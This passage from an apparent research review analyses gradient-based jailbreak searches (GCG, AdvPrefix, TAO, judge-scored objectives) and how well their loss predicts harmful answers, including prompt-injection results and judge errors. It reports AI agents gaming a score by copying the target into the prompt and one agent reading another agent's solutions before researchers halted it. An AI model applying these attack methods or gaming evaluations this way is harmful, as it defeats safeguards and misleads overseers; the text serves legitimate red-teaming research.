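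They propose maximising the average score that a judge gives to answers sampled from the model. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities of harm, this average equals P(harm), so a higher value means a stronger attack. They describe their method as "(asymptotically) consistent". The word "asymptotically" matters in practice because they estimate the average from at most four answers at a time, and some of those are not random samples. If the judge has a blind spot, the search may also find answers that exploit it.

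Consistency also depends on what the attacker wants. The target-opening loss is perfectly consistent if the aim is for sampled answers to begin with those exact words. P(harm) is consistent if the attacker samples one answer, but not if the model uses greedy decoding. A prompt with a 40% chance of harm under sampling may fail every time under greedy decoding, while one with a 30% chance may succeed every time. An inconsistent loss can still be useful because it may rank most pairs of prompts correctly, though the definition cannot show how often it does so.

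### Comparing losses across openings and models

If the request, the opening and the model stay the same, the difference between two suffixes' losses determines exactly how much more likely one makes the opening than the other. A suffix with a loss of 2 makes the opening e (about 2.7) times as likely as a suffix with a loss of 3 does. Changing any of the three makes the comparison harder to interpret.

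One reason is that the loss includes a cost for the choice of words. If every answer that begins with the target opening counts as starting to comply, then

L = −log P(model starts to comply) − log P(these exact words | it starts to comply).

Suppose one model always agrees to provide a bread recipe but chooses evenly among twenty openings. The loss for any one of them is 3.0. Another model refuses half the time and otherwise always uses the target opening. Its loss is lower, at 0.69, even though it refuses more often. Among real models, Zhu and colleagues note that Llama 3 tends to start its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", so a target beginning with "Sure" has a higher loss on that model.

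*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) splits the loss on multiple-choice tests in a similar way, into one part for answering with any of the listed options and another for choosing the right one. Across 49 released models that differed in their *tokeniser*, the program that cuts text into tokens, the differences in loss came mostly from the first part, which has no effect on the test score.

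The length of an opening can make both total and average loss misleading. Adding tokens never lowers the total, because each one adds a loss of zero or more. Under the same prompt, "Here" therefore can't have a higher total loss than "Here is a bread recipe". Adding tokens can lower the average, however, even when the model is no more likely to produce the opening. Suffix B in the earlier bread example had a total loss of 7.30 over five tokens, an average of 1.46. If the opening continued with fifteen more tokens that were certain to follow, the average would fall to 0.37, but the probability of the opening would not change.

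Averages also depend on the tokeniser. Suppose two models each give the same opening a probability of 0.2, but one tokeniser cuts it into 8 tokens and the other into 16. The total loss is 1.6 for both models, but the average per token is 0.2 for the first and 0.1 for the second. *Perplexity*, a common measure of language models, is e raised to the power of the average loss, so it also depends on the tokeniser. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends dividing the total by the number of words or bytes instead, since these are the same whichever tokeniser is used. For a fixed opening, this ranks models as the total does, because every total is divided by the same number.

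Schaeffer and Koyejo object that dividing by bytes still does not make the losses of different models comparable. They consider untrained models that give every token the same probability. The loss per token is then the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 10.8 for 50,000 tokens and 12.2 for 200,000. A larger vocabulary also cuts text into fewer tokens, but this does not cancel out the higher loss per token. On English web text, the untrained model with the lowest loss per byte had a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The vocabulary size with the lowest loss was 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian.

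Their objection concerns how much a model has learned and does not affect the conversion from loss to probability. If the total loss for an opening is 1.6 on one model and 4.6 on another, the first will produce the opening about twenty times as often when both sample their answers. But the gap may come from differences in the models' tokenisers or usual phrasing, so it does not measure how much better the second model's safety training is.

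## Search experiments that use the loss as a yardstick

### How GCG searches

With a suffix of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 500,000 ways to change a single token. Computing the loss for each would take about 500,000 runs of the model for one step of the search, and a search needs many steps. The search also cannot simply follow the gradient, as attacks on images do. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how to change those numbers to lower the loss, but a small change usually produces a list that matches no token.

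GCG uses the gradient only to choose which changes to test. At each step, Zou and colleagues' program computes the gradient once and uses it, as in *HotFlip*, to estimate roughly how every single-token change would affect the loss. For each position in the suffix, it shortlists the tokens with the best estimates. It then randomly samples changes from the shortlists, runs the model on each changed suffix to find its exact loss, and continues from the suffix with the lowest loss.

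Suppose the current loss is 3.0, and the gradient predicts that three possible changes would lower it by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The measured losses after each change are 3.2, 2.6 and 2.9, so GCG makes the second change. A search that relied on the gradient alone would have made the first, raising the loss to 3.2.

The gradient often misranks candidate tokens. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, ran a search with a single changeable token and compared the gradient's ranking of the shortlisted tokens with their ranking by exact loss. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The gradient extrapolates in a straight line from the current token, so its estimates get worse as the replacement gets further away. When the researchers penalised distant tokens, the agreement rose to 0.285. They compared only tokens already on the shortlist, so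 the gradient may still be good at separating the shortlist from the rest of the vocabulary.

Because the estimates are poor, GCG needs many exact measurements. Li and colleagues put the number at about 256,000 per request for the original version. The search can also stall at a suffix where changing any one token raises the loss, even though changing two together would lower it. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) reports runs in which GCG kept testing changes without improving the loss.

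### Exact strings

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two tasks, and in one of them a low loss is almost the same thing as success. They collected 500 harmful strings, 3 to 44 tokens long, and tried to make a model output each of the first 100. The search controlled the user's whole message, and an attack counted as successful only if the model reproduced the string exactly.

The experiments compared GCG with three earlier methods. AutoPrompt tests as many changes per step as GCG, but all of them at one position. GBDA and PEZ make the problem continuous by searching over blends of tokens, which can change gradually, and turning the result back into real tokens.

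| Method | Vicuna-7B: loss | Vicuna-7B: success | Llama-2-7B-Chat: loss | Llama-2-7B-Chat: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 | 0% |
| PEZ | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 0.5 | 25% | 0.9 | 3% |
| GCG | 0.1 | 88% | 0.3 | 57% |

Across the two models combined, the success rate falls steadily as the loss rises. Losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to success rates of 88%, 57%, 25% and 3%, and no method with a loss above 2 succeeded on any string. AutoPrompt and GCG measured the loss the same number of times, so the difference between them comes from which changes each measured.

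The loss matches success here because the goal is the exact string. Any text after the string doesn't matter, other wordings don't count, and no judge interprets the answer, so the gaps between P(opening) and P(harm) don't arise.

The figures still can't be converted exactly into one another, because each loss is a mean over 100 strings. A mean of 0.1 could come from 100 strings with a loss of 0.1 each, or from 88 with a loss of 0.02 and 12 with a loss of 0.7. Also, if the losses are averages per token, greedy decoding may or may not produce a 16-token string, the average length in this collection, at a loss of 0.1.

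### Open-ended requests

The second task is closer to an actual jailbreak. Zou and colleagues wrote 500 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply. Judging this sometimes required a person to read the answer. They optimised a separate suffix for each of 100 requests. They also optimised one universal suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones.

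| Method | Vicuna-7B: own suffix | Vicuna-7B: universal suffix, new requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat: own suffix | Llama-2-7B-Chat: universal suffix, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 4% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 11% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 95% | 98% | 45% | 35% |
| GCG | 99% | 98% | 56% | 84% |

On Vicuna, AutoPrompt and GCG almost tie, although GCG had reproduced more than three times as many exact strings. Open-ended requests are easier because any compliant wording counts and the request itself makes a compliant answer a natural continuation, whereas the exact strings had no request in front of them. Vicuna had only light safety training, so AutoPrompt's weaker search was apparently enough to make it comply, which left GCG little room to do better. On Llama 2, which resisted more, GCG again does better, especially with a universal suffix (84% against AutoPrompt's 35%).

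The near tie on Vicuna shows that a large advantage on one task can disappear on another. The comparison includes losses only for the exact strings, so it does not show how low the loss had to be for Vicuna to comply.

On Llama 2, GCG's universal suffix worked on 84% of new requests, while suffixes made for one particular request worked on only 56%. An ideal search for a single request should do at least as well as the universal suffix, because it could always return that suffix. GCG evidently missed suffixes that would have worked. Either the single-request searches stalled at a higher loss, or they reached a low loss that did not lead to compliance. We can't tell which from the success rates alone.

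Later papers report very different success rates for the same attack. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists rates of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7% for GCG on Llama-2-7B, all with requests from Zou and colleagues' collection, and attributes the spread mainly to randomness in the search. But some of these figures measure different things. The 88% is how often the universal suffix worked on the 25 requests used to optimise it, and the paper that reported it gave a rate of 56% for individual suffixes. Rates also depend on how answers are judged. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that counting successes by an answer's first words consistently gave higher rates than having GPT-4o judge its meaning.

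### Loss and success on newer models

Li and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by running several methods under the same conditions and reporting both measures. Their paper first appeared in 2024, but the current version includes models released as late as February 2026. It compares GCG with the method of Jia and colleagues, with TAO (a 2026 method whose loss also penalises refusals) and with two versions of their own method, Faster-GCG. Faster-GCG tests mostly the same kind of changes as GCG but chooses them more carefully and never tests the same suffix twice. The "++" version also uses a longer string of tokens and places it before the request. Each table cell gives the loss, then the success rate, on 100 harmful requests.

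| Method | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.35 / 58.2% | 0.98 / 47.7% | 0.49 / 80.6% | 0.64 / 64.5% | 0.31 / 77.9% |
| Jia and colleagues | 0.11 / 89.6% | 1.45 / 43.1% | 1.32 / 77.1% | 1.17 / 56.1% | 0.35 / 58.2% |
| TAO | 0.28 / 68.9% | 0.95 / 50.1% | 0.44 / 83.6% | 0.67 / 56.6% | 0.30 / 74.5% |
| Faster-GCG | 0.27 / 66.0% | 0.86 / 54.2% | 0.45 / 81.4% | 0.51 / 67.1% | 0.25 / 78.7% |
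| Faster-GCG++ | 0.17 / 71.4% | 0.65 / 77.6% | 0.35 / 84.2% | 0.47 / 68.6% | 0.15 / 88.7% |

Comparing five methods in pairs on each of five models gives 50 pairs. In 48 of them, the method with the lower loss also has the higher success rate. The same is true of 21 out of 24 pairs on a second set of requests, which covers four of the methods and four of the models. All five exceptions involve TAO, and in each the two losses differ by less than 0.04. The method of Jia and colleagues ranks first on Llama 2 and last on the other four models, by both loss and success rate.

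Lower loss also goes with a higher success rate when only the search changes. On Llama 2, GCG's loss fell from 0.35 to 0.25 when it tested eight times as many changes per step, and its success rate rose from 58.2% to 65.5%. Faster-GCG reached about the same result without the additional tests. Li and colleagues also tried five combinations of its three modifications on Llama 2, and these rank in the same order by loss as by success rate.

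The loss is a poor guide to how success rates compare across models. GCG reached a lower loss on Llama 2 than on Gemma 3 (0.35 against 0.49), but its success rate was also much lower (58.2% against 80.6%). One would expect this if models differ in their usual phrasing and in how often they carry on after the target opening.

Even on a single model, the loss can be misleading when comparing different kinds of methods. AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts instead of swapping individual tokens, had a loss of 5.74 on Gemma 3, about twelve times GCG's. Yet its success rate was 71.8%, the same as that of a GCG variant that uses a smaller model to estimate losses and had a loss of 0.66. Gemma 3 presumably answered many of AutoDAN's prompts without starting with the target opening, and the loss does not measure such successes.

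Li and colleagues' success rate differs slightly from the ASR defined earlier. Two judge models grade each answer between 0 and 1, and the researchers average the grades, so 60% could mean that 60 answers out of 100 were fully harmful or that all 100 were moderately so. For each request, they also try the ten suffixes with the lowest losses and keep the highest grade. The table gives the lowest loss of the ten, but the grade may come from any of them. The comparison therefore shows that searches which reach low losses tend to find successful suffixes, but not that the suffix with the lowest loss is the most successful.

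### Search algorithms written by AI agents

If better searches usually reach lower losses, the loss can be used to rank search methods. It is a single number that a program can compute without a judge. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents the loss as a score and asked them to invent better search algorithms. An agent studied the code and results of 33 existing methods, wrote a new algorithm, ran it with a fixed amount of computing power, looked at the average loss and tried again. The agents did not write attack prompts themselves.

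The targets in the main experiment were harmless, meaningless strings of ten tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. For each target, the algorithm had to find a fifteen-token prompt that made the model output it, with no request or other text present. The researchers chose random strings so that an algorithm had to be good at minimising the loss and could not exploit the meaning of a target, as it might when a request makes a certain opening natural.

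Claude Opus 4.6 was the main agent. It produced 100 versions while working on three models in turn, starting with Qwen-2.5-7B. For comparison, the researchers used a standard tuning program to tune the settings of 25 of the existing methods, with 100 trials each. The table shows results on Qwen-2.5-7B for the strings used during development and for held-out strings the agents had not seen. It also includes the best algorithms from three other agents.

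| Search algorithm | Loss on development strings | Loss on held-out strings |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method, original settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| Existing method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5.5, without shortcut | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5, with shortcut | 0.09 | 0.04 |

These losses appear to be averages per token, since the published algorithms average over the target and the total for ten random tokens would normally be much larger. If so, Claude's loss of 0.26 totals 2.6 over the ten tokens, which gives a probability of about 7% for the whole string. The tuned method's 2.45 totals 24.5, a probability of roughly one in 40 billion. These are typical values rather than averages of the strings' probabilities, and some strings were much harder than others.

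Claude's advantage depends on the model. The same algorithm averaged a loss of 1.85 over five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. But on Llama-2-7B its loss was 4.49, while GCG reached 4.15 with its original settings and 3.05 after tuning. This is surprising because Claude had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on Llama-2-7B, whereas the tuning program had used only Qwen-2.5-7B. On Gemma-2-2B, an existing method with its original settings reached 0.27, compared with 1.41 for Claude's algorithm. A ranking based on one model can therefore be wrong for another.

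The researchers saw no fundamentally new ideas in the winning algorithms. The agents mostly combined parts of existing methods and adjusted their settings, and Claude and Kimi K2.6 independently reached the same combination. Access to earlier work made a large difference. Claude's best loss on the development strings was 2.12 when it started with only GCG and an internet connection, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole collection.

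The older methods kept roughly the places they had in 2023. Their losses, averaged over the five models, were 4.43 for GCG, 9.24 for AutoPrompt, 11.01 for GBDA and 11.21 for PEZ. Geisler and colleagues' method did much worse, at about 16. It was designed to raise a judge's score of the model's actual answers, and a random string gives a judge nothing to assess. The researchers replaced the judge with a count of matching tokens, and they warn that a method that ranks poorly in this test may still be good at jailbreaking. The ranking measures how well a method forces a fixed string, so methods built to avoid relying on one are at a disadvantage.

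### A shortcut to the lowest loss

The lowest loss in the table, 0.04, came from putting the target itself into the prompt at the start of the search, not from a better search. This was possible because the prompt was longer than the target, and GPT-5.5 found the shortcut within eight attempts. Language models readily repeat text that appears in their prompt, so the loss was low before the search had done much. Using random strings had removed the shortcuts that depend on meaning, but copying works with any string.

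The shortcut broke no rule, and the low loss correctly showed that the model had become very likely to output the target. But the researchers wanted the loss to measure the quality of a search algorithm, and here it measured something else. Testing on new targets could not expose this problem, because the shortcut worked equally well on the held-out strings. The researchers told GPT-5.5 not to use the shortcut and left the version that used it out of their main comparison.

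The difference showed when *Claudini* tested the algorithms on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document the model has been asked to process. The target was the single word "Hacked", and the model, Meta-SecAlign-70B, had been specially trained to ignore such instructions. The best algorithms written by Claude and Kimi K2.6 succeeded on all 50 test documents, GPT-5.5's best algorithm without the shortcut on 92%, and the best tuned method on 82%. The version with the shortcut did worse than the tuned method. The injected instruction already contained "Hacked", so another copy probably helped little.

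Apart from the shortcut, the order was the same as on random strings, even though no agent had worked on this model or this task. This is good evidence that the loss had measured general skill at searching. But as in Zou and colleagues' first task, success meant producing an exact string, so the result has no bearing on whether a low loss leads to harmful answers.

In a separate run that started with only GCG, GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude agent was using the same computers, read that agent's current solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier point. If they had let it continue, the loss would have correctly measured the resulting algorithm, but not what GPT-5.5 could do with GCG alone.

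Copying would also lower the target-opening loss in a jailbreak. A suffix that asks the model to repeat "Sure, here is a bread recipe" could have a very low loss, even though the model might stop after that sentence. Li and colleagues exclude this case by defining a successful attack as one that produces the harmful behaviour itself, not just a repetition of the target. A search guided only by the loss would still select such a suffix whenever it makes the opening more likely.

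## Does a lower loss mean a more harmful answer?

### 800 answers read by hand

A suffix that makes a model repeat the target opening and then stop has a low loss but gets the attacker nothing. To find out how often attacks end this way, Zhu and colleagues labelled 800 answers by hand. They had produced the answers by running GCG with the usual "Sure, here is" opening on 50 requests and four open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B). They counted an answer as a success only if the model complied, finished the task and gave realistic detail on the subject of the request.

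They sorted the failures into three groups. In a *direct refusal*, the model declines from the start. In an *incomplete* answer, it begins to comply and then stops or refuses. In an *unfaithful* answer, it writes at length but doesn't provide what the user wanted. If the forbidden request were for a bread recipe, an incomplete answer might be "Sure, here is a bread recipe" and nothing more. An unfaithful one might explain how a video game character collects loaves.

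Roughly 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but in different ways. Llama 2 mostly refused outright and never gave an incomplete answer. Gemma 2 rarely refused outright, and usually began with the target opening but then gave an incomplete or unfaithful answer.

Zhu and colleagues then grouped the attacks by their final loss. As the loss fell, the opening became more likely and direct refusals became rarer, as intended. But incomplete and unfaithful answers replaced the refusals, so the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

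A stronger search would not have solved this problem. Zhu and colleagues tested this by writing the target opening into the model's answer and letting the model continue, which makes the opening certain, as a loss of zero would. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than GCG's because the models still gave incomplete and unfaithful answers. The test isn't a perfect substitute for an optimised attack, since a suffix can also affect what the model writes after the opening, but its results are consistent with those of the attacks that reached a low loss.

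Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers trained the newer models to recover from a bad start, perhaps using the openings that attackers had made popular. This is a guess about training methods, but it fits the contrast between Llama 2 and the later models. If they are right, the target-opening loss became less informative because so many attacks used it.

### How judges inflate success rates

Most researchers rely on a judge model rather than label hundreds of answers by hand. Zhu and colleagues used their human labels to check three common judges, from the benchmarks HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongReject, and a fourth that they built. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human labels.

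| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 93.5% | 84.5% | 92.5% | 76.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 93.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 77.0% |
| StrongReject | 94.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues' judge | 94.0% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 86.0% |

Agreement is a lenient measure when most attacks fail, so even the lowest of these figures may make a judge look better than it is. Zhu and colleagues checked the attacks on Gemma 2 by hand and counted about 10% as successes. A judge that called every attack a failure would therefore have agreed with them about 90% of the time, more often than any of the four judges did.

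On Gemma 2, the existing judges inflated the success rate from about 10% to nearly 40% in the worst case, where most of the successes they counted were therefore false. Their errors came from counting incomplete and unfaithful answers as successes, and they never mistook a direct refusal for one. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the judges' developers worked with answers from older models, which mostly either refused or complied fully.

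Errors of this kind can make the loss look like a better predictor of harm than it is. The search lowers the loss by making the target opening more likely. If a judge accepts an answer that contains little more than that opening, a lower loss will appear to predict success even if the attacker obtains nothing of use.

Zhu and colleagues' own judge is Llama 3.1 70B, instructed to check that an answer is complete and faithful and to explain its reasoning before deciding. It agreed with the human labels 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.3% for StrongReject. They measured this on the same 800 answers they had used to find the other judges' weaknesses, so their judge might do less well on new answers.

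A human label of "harmful" shows whether a model did what the request asked, not how much damage its answer could cause. Zhu and colleagues note that none of the models, even under their improved attack, gave materially harmful information that was not already available on the internet.

### Loss and success during a search

*TACS* (Xiao, 2026), a single-author preprint, tracked both loss and success rate during 500-step searches on Llama 3 8B, each for one universal suffix. GCG's loss fell steadily, but its success rate stayed low for a long time and then rose in irregular bursts. After about step 350, further falls in the loss brought little or no improvement in the success rate, which finished at 20.5%. The success rate of GJO, a later method that loosens the constraints on the target, levelled off in the same way but finished at 61.5%.

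Xiao describes this as *reward hacking*, which means optimising a substitute for a goal so hard that the substitute stops tracking the goal. However, the success rate would level off somewhat even if the loss predicted harmful answers very well, because once the opening is almost certain, lowering the loss further can hardly make it more likely. The low success rate at which GCG levelled off is stronger evidence that the loss is a poor predictor.

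The set-up may also have contributed. The search measured the loss on 20 requests, while the benchmark has 200, so the suffix may have come to fit those 20 better without improving on the others. Xiao reports using two target tokens for every method. If the loss covered only those two tokens, it could carry little information about the rest of the answer.

TACS, Xiao's alternative, tests the same number of suffixes per step but doesn't always keep the one with the lowest loss. It gives extra weight to the first target tokens, estimates how much further each suffix could improve, and penalises suffixes that its scoring rule seems to score too highly. Its final success rate was 96.0%, although its loss was not always the lowest of the three methods. Without the estimate of further improvement, it still reached 80.5%, so that estimate accounts for only a small part of its advantage over GCG.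 HarmBench's judge scored all of these answers, and none of the researchers appears to have checked them, so the exact figures need confirmation.

### Choosing a better opening

Researchers can also test the loss by changing it while keeping the search method the same. The smallest change is to reword the opening. Llama 3 seldom begins an answer with "Sure", so Zhu and colleagues replaced "Sure, here is" with "Here is" and ran GCG again. The new opening was easier to produce, so the final losses were lower. But the model was not much more likely to continue with a useful answer, and the success rates stayed the same or rose only slightly.

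Their full method, AdvPrefix, chooses openings for each model and request. It looks for openings that the model tends to continue into a complete answer and that are not too improbable at the start of the search. It can also aim for several openings at once. For openings o₁ to o_k, the loss is

L(x) = −log [p(o₁ | x) + … + p(o_k | x)].

No opening on the list can be the beginning of another, because the sum would then count some answers twice. Suppose a model starts with "Here is a bread recipe" 30% of the time and with "To bake bread, you need" 40% of the time. Since either opening counts as complying, the loss is −log 0.7, or 0.36. It would be 1.20 if only the first opening counted.

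The table compares GCG's success rates when it targets the standard opening, one selected opening or four selected openings. Each cell gives the rate for a 20-token suffix, then for a 40-token one. Zhu and colleagues' own judge scored the answers.

| Model | Standard opening | One selected opening | Four selected openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0% / 26.1% | 24.0% / 38.6% | 26.0% / 37.5% |
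| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% / 16.4% | 54.6% / 69.7% | 54.0% / 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% / 16.5% | 45.0% / 53.5% | 60.0% / 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2% / 9.5% | 42.0% / 51.0% | 40.0% / 53.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing the opening well. Using four openings instead of one makes a clear difference only on Llama 3.1.

A lower loss does not always come with a much higher success rate. Zhu and colleagues report that a longer suffix, which gives the search more freedom, led to lower final losses with both the standard and the selected openings. With the standard opening, the longer suffix doubled the success rate on Llama 2 but hardly changed it on the three newer models. With one selected opening, it raised the success rate on all four models, by 8.5 to 15.1 percentage points.

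This pattern suggests that the loss is a useful guide when most failed attacks end in a direct refusal. That was the case on Llama 2, so making the opening more likely removed the main obstacle. On Gemma 2, almost no attacks had ended that way, so lowering the loss could help little. The same reasoning may explain part of the contrast with Li and colleagues, who found that search methods with lower losses nearly always had higher success rates. Li and colleagues also had judges grade answers on a scale instead of applying Zhu and colleagues' strict test, and kept the best result from ten suffixes per request.

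Gemma 2 was an extreme case in another experiment, where GCG could rewrite the whole prompt instead of only adding a suffix. With the standard opening, Gemma 2 refused outright in 0.7% of cases, but only 7.4% of the attacks succeeded and 81.9% produced unfaithful answers. Since the original request no longer had to appear in the prompt, the search could make the opening likely without preserving what the request asked for. A selected opening raised the success rate to 51.2%.

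Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to select the openings and to score the attacks, so the method could have overfitted to that judge. To check, they also scored the whole-prompt experiment with the other three judges. On Llama 3, the success rate rose from 14.1% to 79.5% with their own judge, from 14.5% to 84.2% with StrongReject's, and from 38.0% to 82.2% with JailbreakBench's. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on using their judge, but its size varies between judges. On Llama 3.1, the gain was about 12 percentage points with their own judge and less than 6 with JailbreakBench's.

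### Scoring whole answers

Selected openings still tie the attack to particular words. The judge-based objective of Geisler and colleagues does not. If h(y) is the judge's score for an answer y, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, the search looks for the prompt x that maximises

expected harm(x) = sum of p(y | x) × h(y) over all answers y.

This sum covers far too many answers to compute, so Geisler and colleagues work with up to four at a time. They compare each answer's score with the average score of the others, and use the difference w as a weight:

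L(x) = −[w₁ × log p(y₁ | x) + … + w_K × log p(y_K | x)].

Suppose three answers have scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, which give them weights of 0.75, −0.45 and −0.30. Minimising this loss makes the first answer more probable and the other two less probable. If all the answers had the same score, every weight would be zero and the search would have no direction, so Geisler and colleagues add a small correction. It makes the answers less probable when they are all harmless and more probable when they are all harmful. The target-opening loss is a special case that treats the fixed opening as the only answer and gives it a weight of 1.

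One of the four answers begins with the standard target opening, one comes from greedy decoding, and one comes from sampling. The fourth is the most likely of the harmful answers the model has produced so far, if there are any. Once the model has produced a harmful answer, the search tries to make that answer more likely. On Llama 3, adding only the sampled answer left the success rate at about 35%. Adding the harmful answer as well raised it to 56%, and then adding the greedy answer raised it to 73%.

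The scores from HarmBench's judge are nearly always close to 0 or 1, so, like yes-or-no feedback, they give the search little direction. Geisler and colleagues reduce this problem by also scoring shorter beginnings of each answer. They keep the target opening among the answers too, which gives the search something to work towards before its first success.

They tested the objective on 200 HarmBench requests, with one attack per request and greedy decoding. The search method was GCG in both columns.

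| Model | Target-opening loss | Judged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

The gain is smallest on Vicuna, where the ordinary loss already worked well. On Llama 3, the success rate more than doubled. The 35% for ordinary GCG on Llama 3 is well above the 12.8% that Zhu and colleagues found with a suffix of the same length. The two studies used different requests and different judges, so it's unclear how much of that gap comes from the judge.

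GCG uses the loss both to propose changes and to decide which one to keep, and a further experiment on Llama 3 tested these uses separately. When Geisler and colleagues proposed changes at random but chose among them by judged harm, the attack did much better than ordinary GCG. Proposing changes with the gradient of the target-opening loss and choosing by judged harm also worked well. The main weakness of the target-opening loss was therefore in choosing which change to keep at each step.

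Geisler and colleagues also describe an attack on Llama 3 in which a sampled answer was harmful at step 7 and the greedy answer became harmful at step 17. The target-opening loss fell during the first few steps but rose again after step 17, because the search had found a way for the model to comply that didn't depend on the original opening. This is only one example, but it shows that an attack can improve while its target-opening loss gets worse.

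It is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the judge, because the same HarmBench judge guided the search and scored the result in the GCG experiments. Geisler and colleagues looked at random examples of successful attacks and saw no systematic problems. But one of their printed examples, which Zhu and colleagues would probably have called unfaithful, answers a request about downloading pirated files by telling the user to avoid copyrighted material.

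A second search method, Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), provides a better check because one HarmBench judge guided the search and another scored the answers. When the search optimised the first judge's score on Gemma 1.1 2B, that judge rated 96% of the attacks as successful, while the second judge rated only 70% of answers of the same length as successful. With the target-opening loss, the figures were 66% and 58%. The much wider gap in the first case is what one would expect if the search had partly exploited the first judge's errors.

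When the scoring judge was given longer answers, it still accepted a higher share from the judged-harm search (82%) than from the ordinary one (56%). The new objective also did better on the other four models, by 5 to 30 percentage points. Both judges come from the same benchmark, so they may share errors that this comparison can't reveal.

### Penalising what follows the opening

Besides using a judge, an attack can take the rest of the answer into account by penalising undesirable text after the target opening. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds such a penalty to the target-opening loss. This is the method called TAO in Li and colleagues' comparison.

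The loss has two stages. The first combines the loss on the target opening with a penalty that grows as a refusal becomes more likely to follow the opening. The refusals are ones the model wrote in response to earlier attempts. Once the model's actual answer begins with the target opening, the second stage penalises whatever the model wrote after it, to steer the search towards a different continuation. If refusals keep returning, the search goes back to the first stage.

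The second stage needs no example of a harmful answer and no judge during the search. But it gives less guidance than a judge would, because it pushes the model away from one continuation without indicating which other one would be better.

Xu and colleagues checked answers more thoroughly than most. They filtered out refusals by looking for set phrases, had GPT-4 Turbo assess the remaining answers, and reviewed by hand those that passed. On Llama 2, their complete method succeeded on every request in their component tests, compared with 55% for GCG. But it also includes a new way of choosing which tokens to try, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

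They also ran a version with the new search method but without the two-stage loss, and it succeeded on 65% of requests, compared with 100% with that loss. The new loss may not explain the whole difference, because the two versions also had different target openings. The 65% version used an opening proposed by Jia and colleagues, in which the model describes its own answer as harmful, while the 100% version used a plain opening.

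In another experiment, they combined Jia and colleagues' opening with the complete two-stage method. The success rate was again 65%, and the search took an average of 716 steps, compared with 620 without the two-stage loss.

| | Jia and colleagues' opening | Plain opening |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, new search method | 65% | not in the comparison |
| Two-stage loss, new search method | 65% | 100% |

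The two-stage loss didn't change the success rate with one opening and reached 100% success with the other. Without a result for the plain opening with the ordinary loss, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from penalising refusals and how much from changing the opening. Xu and colleagues argue that asking a model to admit harm conflicts with its safety training, which would make the choice of opening important. Zhu and colleagues similarly conclude that a well-chosen opening can matter more than a lower loss.

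Adding only the second stage to the first made little difference. The success rate stayed at 100%, and the average number of steps fell from 261 to 243.

### What the replacements cost

The target-opening loss takes little compute to calculate because the model doesn't have to write an answer. This is also true during the search with AdvPrefix, but choosing the openings beforehand requires generating and judging many answers. Geisler and colleagues found that this took about five minutes per request for Llama 3, using two high-end graphics processors. An attacker or tester can reuse the chosen openings for the same model and request.

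Using judged harm as the objective makes each step slower, because the model has to write answers and the judge has to score them. In Geisler and colleagues' tests, an ordinary GCG step took 1.3 seconds. A step with their objective took 2.6 seconds when the answers were short and harmless, and 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful. At those speeds, a 500-step search takes about 11 minutes with the ordinary loss and up to 110 minutes with theirs.

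The extra time doesn't explain the better results. Geisler and colleagues also ran ordinary GCG for 5,000 steps, ten times as many as usual. On Llama 3, optimising for judged harm still gave a higher success rate than ordinary GCG for most running times.

They also compared the two replacements directly on Llama 3. When the search minimised only the probability-based loss, the success rate was 35% with the standard opening and 70% with an opening chosen by AdvPrefix. Optimising for judged harm instead gave 73% with the standard opening and 81% with AdvPrefix. On this model, choosing a better opening brought most of the benefit and took much less computation per step than using judged harm.

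With the two-stage loss, the model writes one answer per step, but each step takes at most about a quarter longer. Xu and colleagues measured 6.1 seconds per step in the first stage and 7.1 in the second, compared with 5.7 for Jia and colleagues' method on the same hardware. Of the three replacements, the two-stage loss depends least on a judge, since its search doesn't use one. AdvPrefix relies on a judge to select openings, and judged harm relies on one throughout.

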